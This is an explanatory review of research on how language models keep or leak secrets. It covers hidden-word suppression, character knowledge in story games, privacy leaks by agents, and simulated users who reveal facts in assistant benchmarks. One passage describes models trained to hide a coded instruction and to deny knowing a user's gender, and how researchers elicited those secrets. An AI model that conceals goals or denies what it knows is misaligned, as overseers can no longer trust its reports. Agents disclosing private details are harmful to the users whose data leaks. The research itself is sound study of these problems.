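Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found the same order in three small open-weight models. They asked the models to describe, for example, an arctic environment, with or without a ban on mentioning white bears. In tests on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions obeyed the ban but were slightly closer in meaning to the banned idea than descriptions written without the ban. The model paid no more attention overall to the banned words than when it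 had to include them, although some of its attention components did focus on them more. They call this evidence correlational. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, likewise found components in the middle layers that made a forbidden word more likely, while early layers suppressed it.

A model can represent a word internally without the word affecting its text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models copied a sentence after being told not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Most of them still represented the word more strongly than a baseline, but in newer models such as Opus 4.1, that representation had faded by the final layer, just before the model produces its next word. A faint representation might matter more in a story, where the model has to choose its words, than in copying, where it has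 no choice.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated this test on 14 open-weight models. The trace of the unwanted word was close to the baseline, often slightly above it. The difference between telling a model to think about the word and telling it not to showed no clear trend with model size, whereas story leakage seemed to rise sharply with size.

To show that the trace causes the leak, an experimenter would have to change the trace while the model writes. Anthropic's researchers did this with rhyming couplets, and the whole line changed when they replaced the pattern for a rhyme word that Claude had planned. The same method could replace the trace of "violin" with that of "cactus" in a model that is hiding "violin". If readers then matched the story to "cactus", the trace would be causing the leak. If removing the trace made the model write "violin" openly, that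 would be evidence that the model needs the trace to avoid the word.

Holtzman and West's decoy experiment is a rough version of such a test. They told models to keep one word secret and to focus on a second word instead, without mentioning either. For Llama 4, the reader's accuracy fell to 51% on the real secret but was 71% on the decoy. Accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus and changed little for Sonnet.

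In 75 further trials, readers named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both for the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes toward one idea at a time, but it is weak evidence, because if the two were independent we would expect both in only 75 × (12/75) × (9/75) ≈ 1.4 trials. The shift toward the decoy is more convincing. A game designer might use it by giving the narrator a false suspect to think about.

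### Models trained to guard a word

In these experiments, the secret was in the context. Researchers have also trained secrets into the weights, using a version of the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about one word. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to work it out from the hints it learned to give.

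None of the models revealed its word when asked plainly. A second model that read the hints guessed the word from a single reply 54.5% of the time, and for 95% of the Taboo models it was right at least once in ten replies. This is unsurprising, since the hints were meant to help a player guess. Tools that read the model's internal values did worse. Their top guess was right at least once in ten replies for 35% of the models. With five guesses per reply, the better tool reached 75%.

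*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two less obvious kinds of secret. One model followed a coded instruction that it would not disclose. Another gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. On ordinary requests, reading the models' internal values usually helped a separate model identify the secret, but the most effective methods overall used only the models' text.

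An earlier draft reported much better results from internal readings of the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to training on too narrow a set of conversations, which made the secret unrealistically prominent inside the model. They corrected it by adding unrelated conversations to the training data. The first Taboo study's results from internal readings may be too high for the same reason.

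With the corrected training, neither a Taboo model's text nor its internal values revealed much when someone asked it directly for its word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without retrieving the word. The model may therefore need to attend to a secret only when it has to write around it, and a refusal might reveal less than a long answer that carefully avoids the secret.

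## Which ways of separating the characters work?

A designer can tell the model that the cook doesn't know about the poison, ask it to work out what she knows before it speaks for her, or remove any mention of the poison from the context. Zhang tried all of these on the same 48 scenes with six open-weight models. Each cell of the table gives net use of hidden facts in points, followed by permitted use as a percentage.

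| Method | Unheard speech | Foreign speech | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 57.2 / 89.7 | 31.0 / 91.5 | 45.7 / 79.3 | 56.8 / 94.2 |
| Full scene plus a written rule | 34.4 / 93.4 | 32.3 / 95.6 | 27.2 / 96.6 | 31.3 / 96.8 |
| Model filters the scene itself | 47.7 / 93.5 | 2.0 / 62.9 | 22.2 / 81.5 | 4.8 / 53.0 |
| System removes the event | 0.1 / 89.1 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | −0.1 / 90.9 |
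| Character view | 0.1 / 89.0 | −0.1 / 87.8 | −0.1 / 80.5 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

### Telling the model what the character knows

The full scene already had a yes-or-no field for whether the character perceived the event, and the written rule expressed the same limit in a sentence. Adding the rule clearly reduced net use for every kind of event except foreign speech, as in the test of all 11 open-weight models. It also raised permitted use, most of all for visible actions, perhaps because it made clear when the character *had* perceived something.

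A rule like this is easy to add, so a designer may as well include it, but these models still leaked at about 30 points on average. Results also varied widely between models. In the game scenes, a sentence stating that the character doesn't speak the language brought three of 11 open-weight models below 20 points, while six stayed between 39 and 69. Most of the proprietary models hardly leaked even without such a rule. For them, clear fields and rules may be enough to keep a character from naming a hidden fact, although the fact is still in the context and could affect the text in other ways.

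### Asking the model to filter the scene

The model can also rewrite the scene from the character's viewpoint and then answer from that rewrite. In the table, this nearly eliminated leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but the models also cut much of what the character was allowed to know. They failed to remove most of the unheard speech.

A simpler version is Zhang's *list-first* prompt, which has the model "list only what X can perceive and understand right now", where X is the character, and then answer from that list. Across the 11 open-weight models, it reduced net use in the game scenes by 64.7% on average. This is a relative reduction, so at that average a model that leaked at 60 points would drop to about 21. When a working translator let the character understand the speech, permitted use fell by only 2 points.

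The prompt worked almost perfectly for some models and did little for others, so the average combines very different results. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, kept the hidden information out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 53%. Six models listed unheard speech as something the character had heard, in 39% to 93% of cases.

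A faulty list defeats the purpose of the prompt. Suppose the scene states that Mira could not hear where the glove is, but the model lists "the glove is in the church" among the things she perceived. A model that follows its instructions will then repeat this fact, because it is listed as something Mira knows.

Zhang recommends the list-first prompt when the system has no record of what each character can perceive, provided something checks the list for hidden facts. A full check would need that record. A partial check is still possible in a murder mystery, because the designer knows the few facts that matter most and a program can search the cook's list for mentions of the poison and the butler's name.

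The idea comes from *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which used it on false-belief questions like the one about Sally's marble. Its method, SimToM, first prompts the model to pick out the events in a story that a character knows about. A second prompt then gives the model only those events and the question. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy, in percent, on the false-belief questions of two tests, where guessing would give 50%.

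| Method | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Full story, direct answer | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| Full story, step-by-step reasoning | 34.0 | 56.3 |
| Filtering and answering in one prompt | 58.8 | 50.8 |
| Filtering and answering in two prompts | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| Two prompts, with examples of good filtering | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Answering from a story that people had filtered | 96.0 | 96.0 |

With one prompt, the whole story is still in the context when the model answers, and models often gave the true state of the world instead of the character's belief. The last row comes from a smaller sample of questions, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 could answer well from a correctly filtered story and that most of its remaining errors came from the filtering. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but the failures of Zhang's list-first prompt also come from filtering errors.

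Stories with an all-knowing narrator suit this method because the model only has to delete events. Wilf and colleagues also tried 30 questions from everyday writing, where the model had to infer what someone knew or felt. In one case, it guessed that a person who hadn't returned a message was busy with schoolwork, based on a passing mention of studying. In another, it made up the whole premise of the person's perspective.

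### One private message, three inputs

A system that has a record of who perceived what can prepare the context itself. Suppose Mira is in the room when Alex sends Jo a private message about the glove. Mira's companion then asks her what information she got about the glove and its location. The inputs below follow Zhang's format, with simplified field names. The character description and the companion's question are the same in each input.

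The full scene contains the message and a field stating that Mira can't read it:

```
{"character": "Mira Sen",
 "scene": "A community team is preparing an activity.",
 "events": [{"actor": "Alex",
             "kind": "private message",
             "recipient": "Jo",
             "readable_by_Mira": false,
             "content": "The glove is in the church."}]}
```

Event removal deletes the whole entry:

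```
{"character": "Mira Sen",
 "scene": "A community team is preparing an activity.",
 "events": []}
```

The character view replaces it with what Mira could see:

```
{"character": "Mira Sen",
 "scene": "A community team is preparing an activity.",
 "observations": ["Alex visibly sends a message."]}
```

If Alex had sent the message to Mira, her view would include its full text.

With the character view, average net use across all 11 open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero, while permitted use changed by only 0.6 points. In the search test, moving the hidden object no longer affected where characters looked. In the six-model comparison, however, permitted use fell by 3 to 4 points for foreign speech and private messages, so the view may slightly reduce permitted use in some models.

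Net use falls to zero because the design shows Mira the same thing whether the message is about the glove or the broom. It would be about zero for any model, however badly the model handles secrets.

Deleting the event stops the leak equally well, but Mira then has no reason to think that Alex sent anything. In four of the models, Zhang counted how often characters mentioned the visible part of a hidden event. They did so in 100% of replies with the character view, 73% with the full scene and 32% after event removal. The last figure may be above zero because the companion's question can imply that something happened. In a mystery, a clue is lost if a witness forgets seeing the butler at the sideboard, so the character view is worth the extra work.

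### Memories that record who knows each fact

A character in a long story needs more background than fits in a short scene description. Tang and colleagues found that searching the whole book for that background also retrieves facts the character couldn't know.

Their own system, ReverieMem, attaches to each fact a list of the characters who may know it. A character can qualify in four ways: by taking part in an event, by observing it, by belonging to an organization in which the information is public, or because everyone in the story's world knows it. If *F* is the set of all facts and *V*(*f*) is the set of characters who may know fact *f*, a search on behalf of character *c* covers only

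*F*_c = {*f* in *F* : *c* is in *V*(*f*)}.

In *A Study in Scarlet*, for example, Sherlock Holmes deduces a messenger's background while Inspector Lestrade is elsewhere. Lestrade is not on the list for that fact, so a search for Lestrade can't return it.

The system also stores a first-person summary of every scene the character was in. To answer a question, it first finds the relevant scenes and then searches the permitted facts for missing details. If neither supports an answer, the prompt tells the model to say, in character, that it doesn't know.

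Tang and colleagues compared this with six other methods on 4,386 multiple-choice questions, all running on GPT-5-mini. BookWorld, an earlier system for simulating novels, had the best combined score of those six. This score is a weighted harmonic mean, so it is low if a system does badly on either kind of question.

| System | Permitted questions answered correctly (%) | Forbidden questions declined (%) | Combined |
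|---|---|---|---|
| BookWorld | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Same facts, no limits on who may know them | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Same facts, random lists of who may know them | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| No store of facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |

The random lists are the most informative comparison. With them, the system declined almost as many forbidden questions as before but answered fewer than half as many permitted ones correctly. Choosing the right facts to hide therefore mattered mainly for answering permitted questions. The system with no store of facts declined the most forbidden questions, but it also declined or got wrong nearly every question the character should have been able to answer.

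ReverieMem's advantage may be smaller in practice. The same labels control its searches and determine which questions count as forbidden, so the test can't penalize a wrong label. A language model drafted the labels, and Tang and colleagues checked them against the novels, without independent annotators. Even with labels that matched the test, the system failed to decline about 19% of the forbidden questions. The model may have guessed, inferred the answer from permitted facts or remembered the novel from its training.

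MENTOR, another system from 2026, keeps a separate memory for each role so that information doesn't pass between roles, according to Zhang. A separate memory works much like a list of permitted facts, as long as the system records each event only in the memories of the characters who perceived it.

### What a character view needs

Zhang's scenes came with correct records of who perceived each event. A game engine can often calculate this from walls, distances and languages, but a program that reads a story has to infer it. If the record wrongly states that the cook overheard a quarrel, her view will include the quarrel, and the model may have her mention it. If the record leaves out something she did hear, she will deny knowing about it. The record also has to change during play. When the butler confesses to the cook in the pantry, the system must add the confession to her view without adding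 it to the gardener's.

The wording of the view can reveal hidden information. A model that has read the full scene might write that Alex "nervously hides something small", which tells Mira more than she could see. Holtzman and West's stories show that a secret can easily influence text that never names it. Fixed sentences such as "Alex visibly sends a message" avoid this because they are the same whatever the message contains.

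A character view also lets the character draw conclusions. If the cook saw the butler carry the decanter upstairs and later hears the doctor say the wine was poisoned, she can suspect the butler without any hidden information leaking. A fair mystery depends on such inferences. But the model may make them more quickly than the cook should, just as models playing the chameleon often guessed the secret word from a single clue. A character view doesn't help with this, or with the similar problem of making the cook ignorant of foxglove.

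Some part of the system also has to see everything, such as a director that decides whether the butler gets to the decanter before the player does. A narrator then describes the result. If one model call does both jobs, anything it gives away in a description becomes something the characters in the room are allowed to know. Having one call decide what happens and another describe it from only the visible result can reduce this risk. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several people, similarly distinguishes information that an agent shares inappropriately from information that reaches the wrong user's agent. When everyone uses the same agent, the rate for the second is 100% by definition, even if the agent never shares anything it shouldn't.

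### Characters who give away their own secrets

Separate contexts can't help when a character is supposed to know the secret, as the hidden-role games showed. The secret then stays hidden only if the model avoids revealing it while playing that character.

Privacy studies test this ability directly, because an assistant with access to someone's email or medical details has to decide what to tell other people. Many use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that privacy depends on whether information is shared in ways that suit the setting. A patient's illness is appropriate information for a doctor but usually not for a landlord.

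*Can LLMs keep a secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConfAIde, an early test of language models with four levels of difficulty. At the simplest level, the model is only asked how sensitive a type of information is. At the third, Emma has helped Oliver through a rare blood disease, and they have agreed to keep it private. When their friend Jack reveals that he has the same disease, the model has to decide what Emma should say. GPT-4 revealed such secrets 22% of the time and ChatGPT 93%. At the fourth level, the model writes a meeting summary for everyone, including Kate, who arrived after a colleague had discussed her health in confidence. GPT-4 passed private information to the wrong people 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although both had been instructed to preserve privacy. Zhang notes that PrivacyLens, another test from 2024, also found that models disclose information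 even when they can state the norm against doing so.

*Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?* (Hemken, Koneru et al., 2025) studied agents that had to tell legitimate requests for an organization's internal data from illegitimate ones. People reached up to 79% accuracy. Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini did not beat them with prompting alone, but reached up to 98% after training on the task. Since people often disagreed with the test's answers, part of that gain may come from learning which requests this test counts as legitimate.

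### Does a social setting make agents leak more?

Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, report that OpenAI models violated privacy 45.3% of the time in a social setting, compared with 19.95% in isolation. They built a simulated Reddit-like platform where agents could browse, post, reply and keep notes. Each agent had a profile of a fictional human with about 97 personal details.

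The two percentages come from different tests. The 19.95% comes from CIMemories, in which an assistant with a store of personal details performs tasks such as applying for a loan. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), CIMemories labels each detail as appropriate or inappropriate for each task. The other percentage comes from the social platform, where a model judge marked whether each post or reply revealed personal information in any of ten areas, such as health or employment.

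These measures can differ greatly for the same behavior. An agent that revealed only its human's employer, but did so in every post, would leak in 100% of its posts and reveal only about 1% of the details in its profile. Comparing 45.3% with 19.95% therefore can't show how much the social setting adds. Priyanshu and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 45.3%, and they describe their violation counts as an upper bound because the judge can only approximate what is appropriate.

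In the study's other results, the leak rate varied widely with the set-up. When 2,533 agents used the platform for 25 simulated days, roughly 2% of their 111,209 posts and replies leaked (about 2,500). Rates were much higher in a separate experiment that placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the platform. Most of these runs included planted posts in which other agents casually shared their humans' details. Several models then leaked in 50% to 60% or more of cases after 50 actions.

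Replies leaked 12.8% of the time after a reply that leaked, and 1.6% after one that didn't. Priyanshu and colleagues call this social contagion. Part of the difference may come from the topic, since leaks were far more common in forums for introductions than in technical ones, and neighboring replies are always in the same forum. An experimenter could separate the two effects by inserting or removing a leaking reply in otherwise identical threads.

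An instruction not to disclose private information reduced GPT-5's leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482 in the frozen-platform experiment. It helped less with GPT-4o (2,624 to 2,102) and GPT-5-mini (2,889 to 2,194). *AgentSocialBench* (2026) found that privacy instructions can increase partial disclosure. For example, if an agent is allowed to describe an illness as "a personal matter", it may mention a subject it would otherwise have left out.

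### Training discretion and limiting recall

Training can help a model judge when to share information. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the share of details a small Qwen3 model leaked at least once over 48 CIMemories tasks from about 26% to below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* found that training a model to be more helpful may make it volunteer private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

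A system can also limit what the model recalls for each task. *HEAMS* (2026) tested this on 729 tasks with assistants that remember personal details. The table shows the percentage of details the assistants disclosed and the percentage of tasks in which they helped without leaking anything.

| What the assistant can recall | Forbidden details disclosed | Permitted details disclosed | Helpful with no leak |
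|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
| Everything, in the context | 50.8 | 96.5 | 29.1 |
| Details found by the MilaMem memory system | 35.3 | 63.1 | 30.9 |
| MilaMem, limited to details the task needs | 16.7 | 57.5 | 46.0 |

The limit on recall cut forbidden disclosures to a third of the rate seen when the assistants had everything in the context, but they also disclosed far fewer of the details they were supposed to use. They were helpful without leaking in fewer than half of the tasks.

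A game designer can use the same method for some scenes. The butler doesn't need the details of the poisoning to discuss the weather, so the system can leave them out of the context until the player asks about the dinner. The butler then needs those details to lie consistently, and the model has to keep them secret while they are in the context.

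## What do leaks do to tests that use simulated users?

When a simulated user gives away a fact it was supposed to hide in a test of an AI assistant, the assistant's score changes. Developers may then choose or train assistants based on that score.

A simulated user is a model that plays the customer, client or patient in a test. Developers use these models because recruiting people for every test is slow and expensive. Much of this work builds on τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer-service assistants that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024.

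### How τ-bench works

The model playing the customer reads private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The assistant under test reads the company's policy and uses software tools to look up and change records in a database. The two exchange messages, and a program scores the result. The assistant passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the assistant's messages contain all the information the task requires (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

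Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, revised these tasks and added a third domain, telephone support. In one of their retail examples, a customer called Ivan Hernandez asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier. If the store can't cancel a single item, he will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. The facts in this task fall into three groups:

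| The simulated user | In Ivan's case |
|---|---|
| must know and can say at once | his name, his order number and his question about delivery |
| must hold back until it comes up | his zip code, his willingness to cancel everything, his condition about the gift card |
| must never see | whether the order has shipped, the store's refund policy, the final database that counts as a pass |

The standard prompt covers the middle row with the rule "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." The gift-card condition determines whether the store should cancel anything, so an assistant that cancels the order before explaining the refund may fail. If Ivan mentions the condition in his first message, the assistant no longer has to raise the subject.

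That would be a leak, because Ivan reveals something he was told to keep until later. Acting on facts in the last row would also be a leak, but the test's designers can prevent most such leaks by leaving those facts out of his context. Leaks from the middle row are harder to prevent, because the model has to know those facts and judge when to mention them.

### How a leak raises the score

In an invented example, a test has 100 tasks. The assistant needs no extra information for 60 of them and passes them all. Each of the other 40 depends on a fact that the customer reveals only when asked. The assistant asks in 20 of these and passes only those, so its score is 80.

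Now suppose the simulated user volunteers the fact in 30% of the 20 tasks where the assistant doesn't ask. The assistant passes six more tasks and scores 86, although it is no better than before. In general,

score = *e* + *h* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *v*],

where *e* is the number of tasks passed without a question, *h* is the number that depend on a hidden fact, *q* is how often the assistant asks, and *v* is how often the user volunteers the fact when the assistant doesn't ask. Here that gives 60 + 40 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 86.

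The leak adds *h*(1 − *q*)*v* points, so it raises scores most for assistants that rarely ask. This can reverse the ranking of two assistants. Suppose a second assistant passes only 45 of the 60 simple tasks but always asks for the hidden fact, so it scores 85 with or without the leak. The first assistant scores 80 with a user that doesn't leak and 86 with one that does, so a developer testing with the leaky user would pick the assistant that asks too little. Training with the leaky user would also weaken an assistant's incentive to learn to ask.

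### Simulated users who give away the answer

The problem appeared early in tests that used simulated users to evaluate recommender systems. The recommender asks about the user's tastes and tries to find a particular film. If the simulated user has the title in its context, it can recognize a good suggestion, but it can also reveal the title, and the recommender can then pass by repeating it. Zhu and colleagues reported such leaks in 2024.

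*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Nair, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a related leak, in which the simulated user repeats titles from its viewing history instead of describing a taste. To prevent this, a model summarizes up to five of the titles without naming them, so *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas* and *Casino* become a preference for "character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity". This removes the titles from the context, but the model playing the user learned in training which films fit that description and may still name one.

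Nair and colleagues also note that simulated users accept most recommendations, while real users reject nearly half. This also inflates a recommender's score, but it isn't a leak, because a simulated user can accept too many recommendations without having any hidden information.

A simulated patient can spoil a test in the same way by announcing the diagnosis, as Qwen3-32B often did in Baldelli and colleagues' games.

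*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count of such leaks, using a test of legal advice built from 432 Chinese civil judgments. A simulated client describes a dispute but leaves out an important fact, and the assistant has to notice that something is missing and ask about it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plays the client, with the key facts in its context and instructions to answer the assistant's questions but volunteer nothing else.

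To check the client, two legal experts wrote questions for 72 of the cases. One question asked directly for the missing fact, one asked for it in everyday language, and one mentioned only the legal topic. The researchers then deleted the fact from the client's context and repeated the direct question. The table shows percentages of the client's replies.

| Question to the client | Adequate reply | Revealed too much | Factual error |
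|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Everyday language | 91.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Legal topic only | not scored | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Direct, with the fact deleted | 93.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

In the last row, a reply is adequate if the client admits to not knowing. That row mainly tests whether the client invents facts, since it can't leak a fact that isn't in its context. The third row is the best test of discretion, and the client revealed too much in four of its 72 replies (5.6%). With so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. An assistant in the main test can ask up to three questions. If it asked three vague ones, and each had an independent 5.6% chance of drawing out a hidden fact, at least one would succeed about 16% of the time.

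This client was far more discreet than the characters that DeepSeek-V4-Pro played in Zhang's scenes. The models differ, and the client had an easier task because it was allowed to know the facts and its prompt explained in detail which questions to answer.

### Errors that are not leaks

Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, the error rate was 40% in retail, 47% in airline and 16% in telephone support. None of the error types they list is early disclosure, so these figures are not leak rates.

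| Error by the simulated customer | Retail (50 conversations) | Airline (100) | Telephone support (50) | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the conversation's rules, such as turn-taking | 11 | 19 | 0 | Not usually |
| Invents or misstates a detail | 2 | 15 | 0 | No |
| Leaves out a required instruction | 4 | 11 | 0 | No, it withholds |
| Ends the conversation too early | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |

Annotators could have classified an early disclosure as the first type, since the rules require the customer to wait to be asked. Barres and colleagues give the example of a customer who mixes a tool command with ordinary text, which reveals no hidden information. A customer who invents an order's status is wrong about it but isn't using hidden information.

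A leak usually raises the assistant's score, while a customer mistake that makes the task impossible to complete lowers it. The simulated customer made such a mistake in 12% of the retail conversations, 13% of the airline ones and 6% of the telephone ones. In one case, the customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the assistant could make the change. A test with both kinds of error could produce a plausible average score even if many of the individual tasks were scored wrongly.

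### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, then had 31 models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones.

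Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it partly to simulated customers who provide everything at the start. In their example, a simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one writes "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". One model trained to imitate users included 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

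These counts are weak evidence that leaks raised the scores. The retail policy requires the assistant to verify every customer's identity, so a customer who gives an email address early only saves the assistant a question it would have asked anyway. Disclosures are harmful when they reveal facts the assistant might not have thought to ask about, such as Ivan's gift card. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did not count those separately.

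The simulated customers also differed from people in ways unrelated to leaked information. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. If leaks alone explained the rise in success rate from 63.6% to 77.8%, they would have had to turn about 39% of the assistant's failures with people into successes. That is possible, but patience and clear writing probably explain some of the increase.

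Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o, playing the assistant, had a success rate on the retail tasks of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They caution that newer models may have seen the published tasks in training. If so, the model playing the customer might already know how a task should end, which is one of the facts the customer must never see.

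They also recruited people in four countries for 18 of the tasks, chosen for a range of difficulty. With participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time. With people, it succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of runs with simulated customers, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers.

Leaks could help explain the first of these differences but not the second, because a customer who volunteers facts should make the hardest tasks easier. Part of the second difference may come from how Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks. They ran each task five times, and an assistant that passes a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. On those tasks, simulated customers may also have made mistakes that people avoided.

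One simulated customer can't represent all customers either. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

More detailed instructions can improve a simulated user. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on a math problem or a document. It gave GPT-4o a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences and style, and had it repeat the conversation. With the profiles, the rank correlation between ratings of the assistants from simulated conversations and people's own ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for math, and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

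The profiles may leak too, because a model extracted them from the finished conversations. If a writer decides on a formal tone in the sixth message, the simulated writer has that preference from the start. If a poor tutor confuses a student, the profile may describe a struggling student, and the simulated student then struggles with the same tutor. Part of the improved agreement could come from profiles that reveal how the original conversation turned out. Dou and colleagues could test this by extracting each profile from the person's conversation with a different assistant.

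None of these comparisons isolates the effect of leaks. To do that, an experimenter would run the same tasks twice with the same simulated user, once with the hidden facts in its context from the start and once with each fact added only when the assistant asks for it.

### Adding facts only when the assistant asks

The telephone-support tasks in τ²-Bench come close to the second arrangement. A program simulates the customer's phone, and the customer has 30 tools for checking or changing it. In one task, John Smith's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The instructions for the model playing him mention only the lack of service. When the assistant asks him to check the phone, the model uses a tool and reads the result. Until then, it can't reveal either cause because neither is in its context.

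Once the tool returns a result, the model has to judge what to tell the assistant. In the sample conversation, the assistant asked about airplane mode and the signal. The result showed that airplane mode was on and the SIM card was invalid. John mentioned airplane mode and the missing signal but not the SIM card, so the assistant had to ask about it later. A real customer who had just read the same result might well have mentioned the SIM card.

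Barres and colleagues credit this design for the lower error rate in telephone support. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks also differ in other ways from the retail and airline ones, and they had not yet tried the design in those domains. The design suits facts that a customer can look up on a device. Ivan's feelings about gift cards would need another method, such as a program that adds the condition to his context when the assistant mentions refunds.

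*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system of this kind for companion chatbots, where a user may confide in the chatbot only once it has earned some trust. The simulated user has five ordered disclosure gates. The chatbot's behavior in each turn determines whether the next gate opens, and the user becomes more guarded again if the chatbot damages the relationship. The chatbot therefore can't learn everything just by asking many questions.

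A gate needs to recognize relevant questions, and LexPilot offers modest evidence that a model can do this. Its automated judge accepted 95.8% of the direct questions as requests for the missing fact, 93.1% of the everyday ones and 5.6% of those that mentioned only the legal topic.

Gates would be most useful in tests where assistants often fail to ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has assistants order food, book travel and run similar errands for 56 invented people. The assistant has to infer each person's preferences from past conversations and purchases. Some tasks also depend on a circumstance that these records don't contain, so the assistant has to ask the user or look for it elsewhere. Claude models averaged 46.0% on the tasks that required only inference and 27.4% on those with a missing circumstance. DeepSeek models scored 44.1% and 27.8%. Because assistants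 fail so many of the tasks with a missing circumstance, a user who volunteered it could raise their scores on them considerably.

### Users who withhold too much

A simulated user can also withhold information that a person would give. In the invented example, suppose the user never volunteers the fact but also fails to provide it in 30% of the 20 tasks where the assistant asks. The score drops from 80 to 74. If the user volunteers the fact in some tasks and withholds it in others, the assistant could wrongly pass six tasks and wrongly fail six others, and the score would be 80 again even though 12 results are wrong.

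Even a simulated user that follows the rule may be unrealistic, because people sometimes mention things before anyone asks. If real customers volunteered the fact in 20% of the tasks where the assistant didn't ask, the assistant would score 84 with them. A simulated user that never volunteered the fact would underestimate that score by four points, and the leaky one would overestimate it by two. The best standard for a simulated user is therefore how much people disclose in the same situation, which designers can learn only by watching people.

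In a small study in LexPilot, sixteen students read about a case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the eight others included 68.1%. A simulated client without legal training should therefore omit a good deal at first, but not everything important.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured how withholding affects an assistant. The table shows how well three models' predictions agreed with the court's verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The hesitant client gives a vague reply to the first relevant question and answers properly if the assistant asks again.

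| Assistant | Asks nothing | Hesitant client | Client answers when asked | Full facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The hesitant client lowered every assistant's score by 0.03 to 0.04, partly because a repeated question used up one of the assistant's three questions. The last column gives a rough upper limit on what leaks could add. A client who volunteered everything could raise the scores by 0.13 to 0.16, more than the assistants gained by asking questions. The limit is rough because the complete consultations differ from the others in wording as well as facts.

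Instructions alone may not produce the right balance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to make it behave more like the people they had observed, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the assistant's success rates with the simulated user moved further from its success rates with people.

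### Can newer metrics detect a leak?

Several tests from the autumn of 2026 score the simulated user instead of the assistant. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks simulated customers against 2,141 criteria in 375 tasks, some of them from τ-bench's domains. It counts premature disclosure and missed information as separate kinds of error, so the two can't cancel out. The other two kinds of error it counts, straying from the goal and making unfounded statements, are not leaks.

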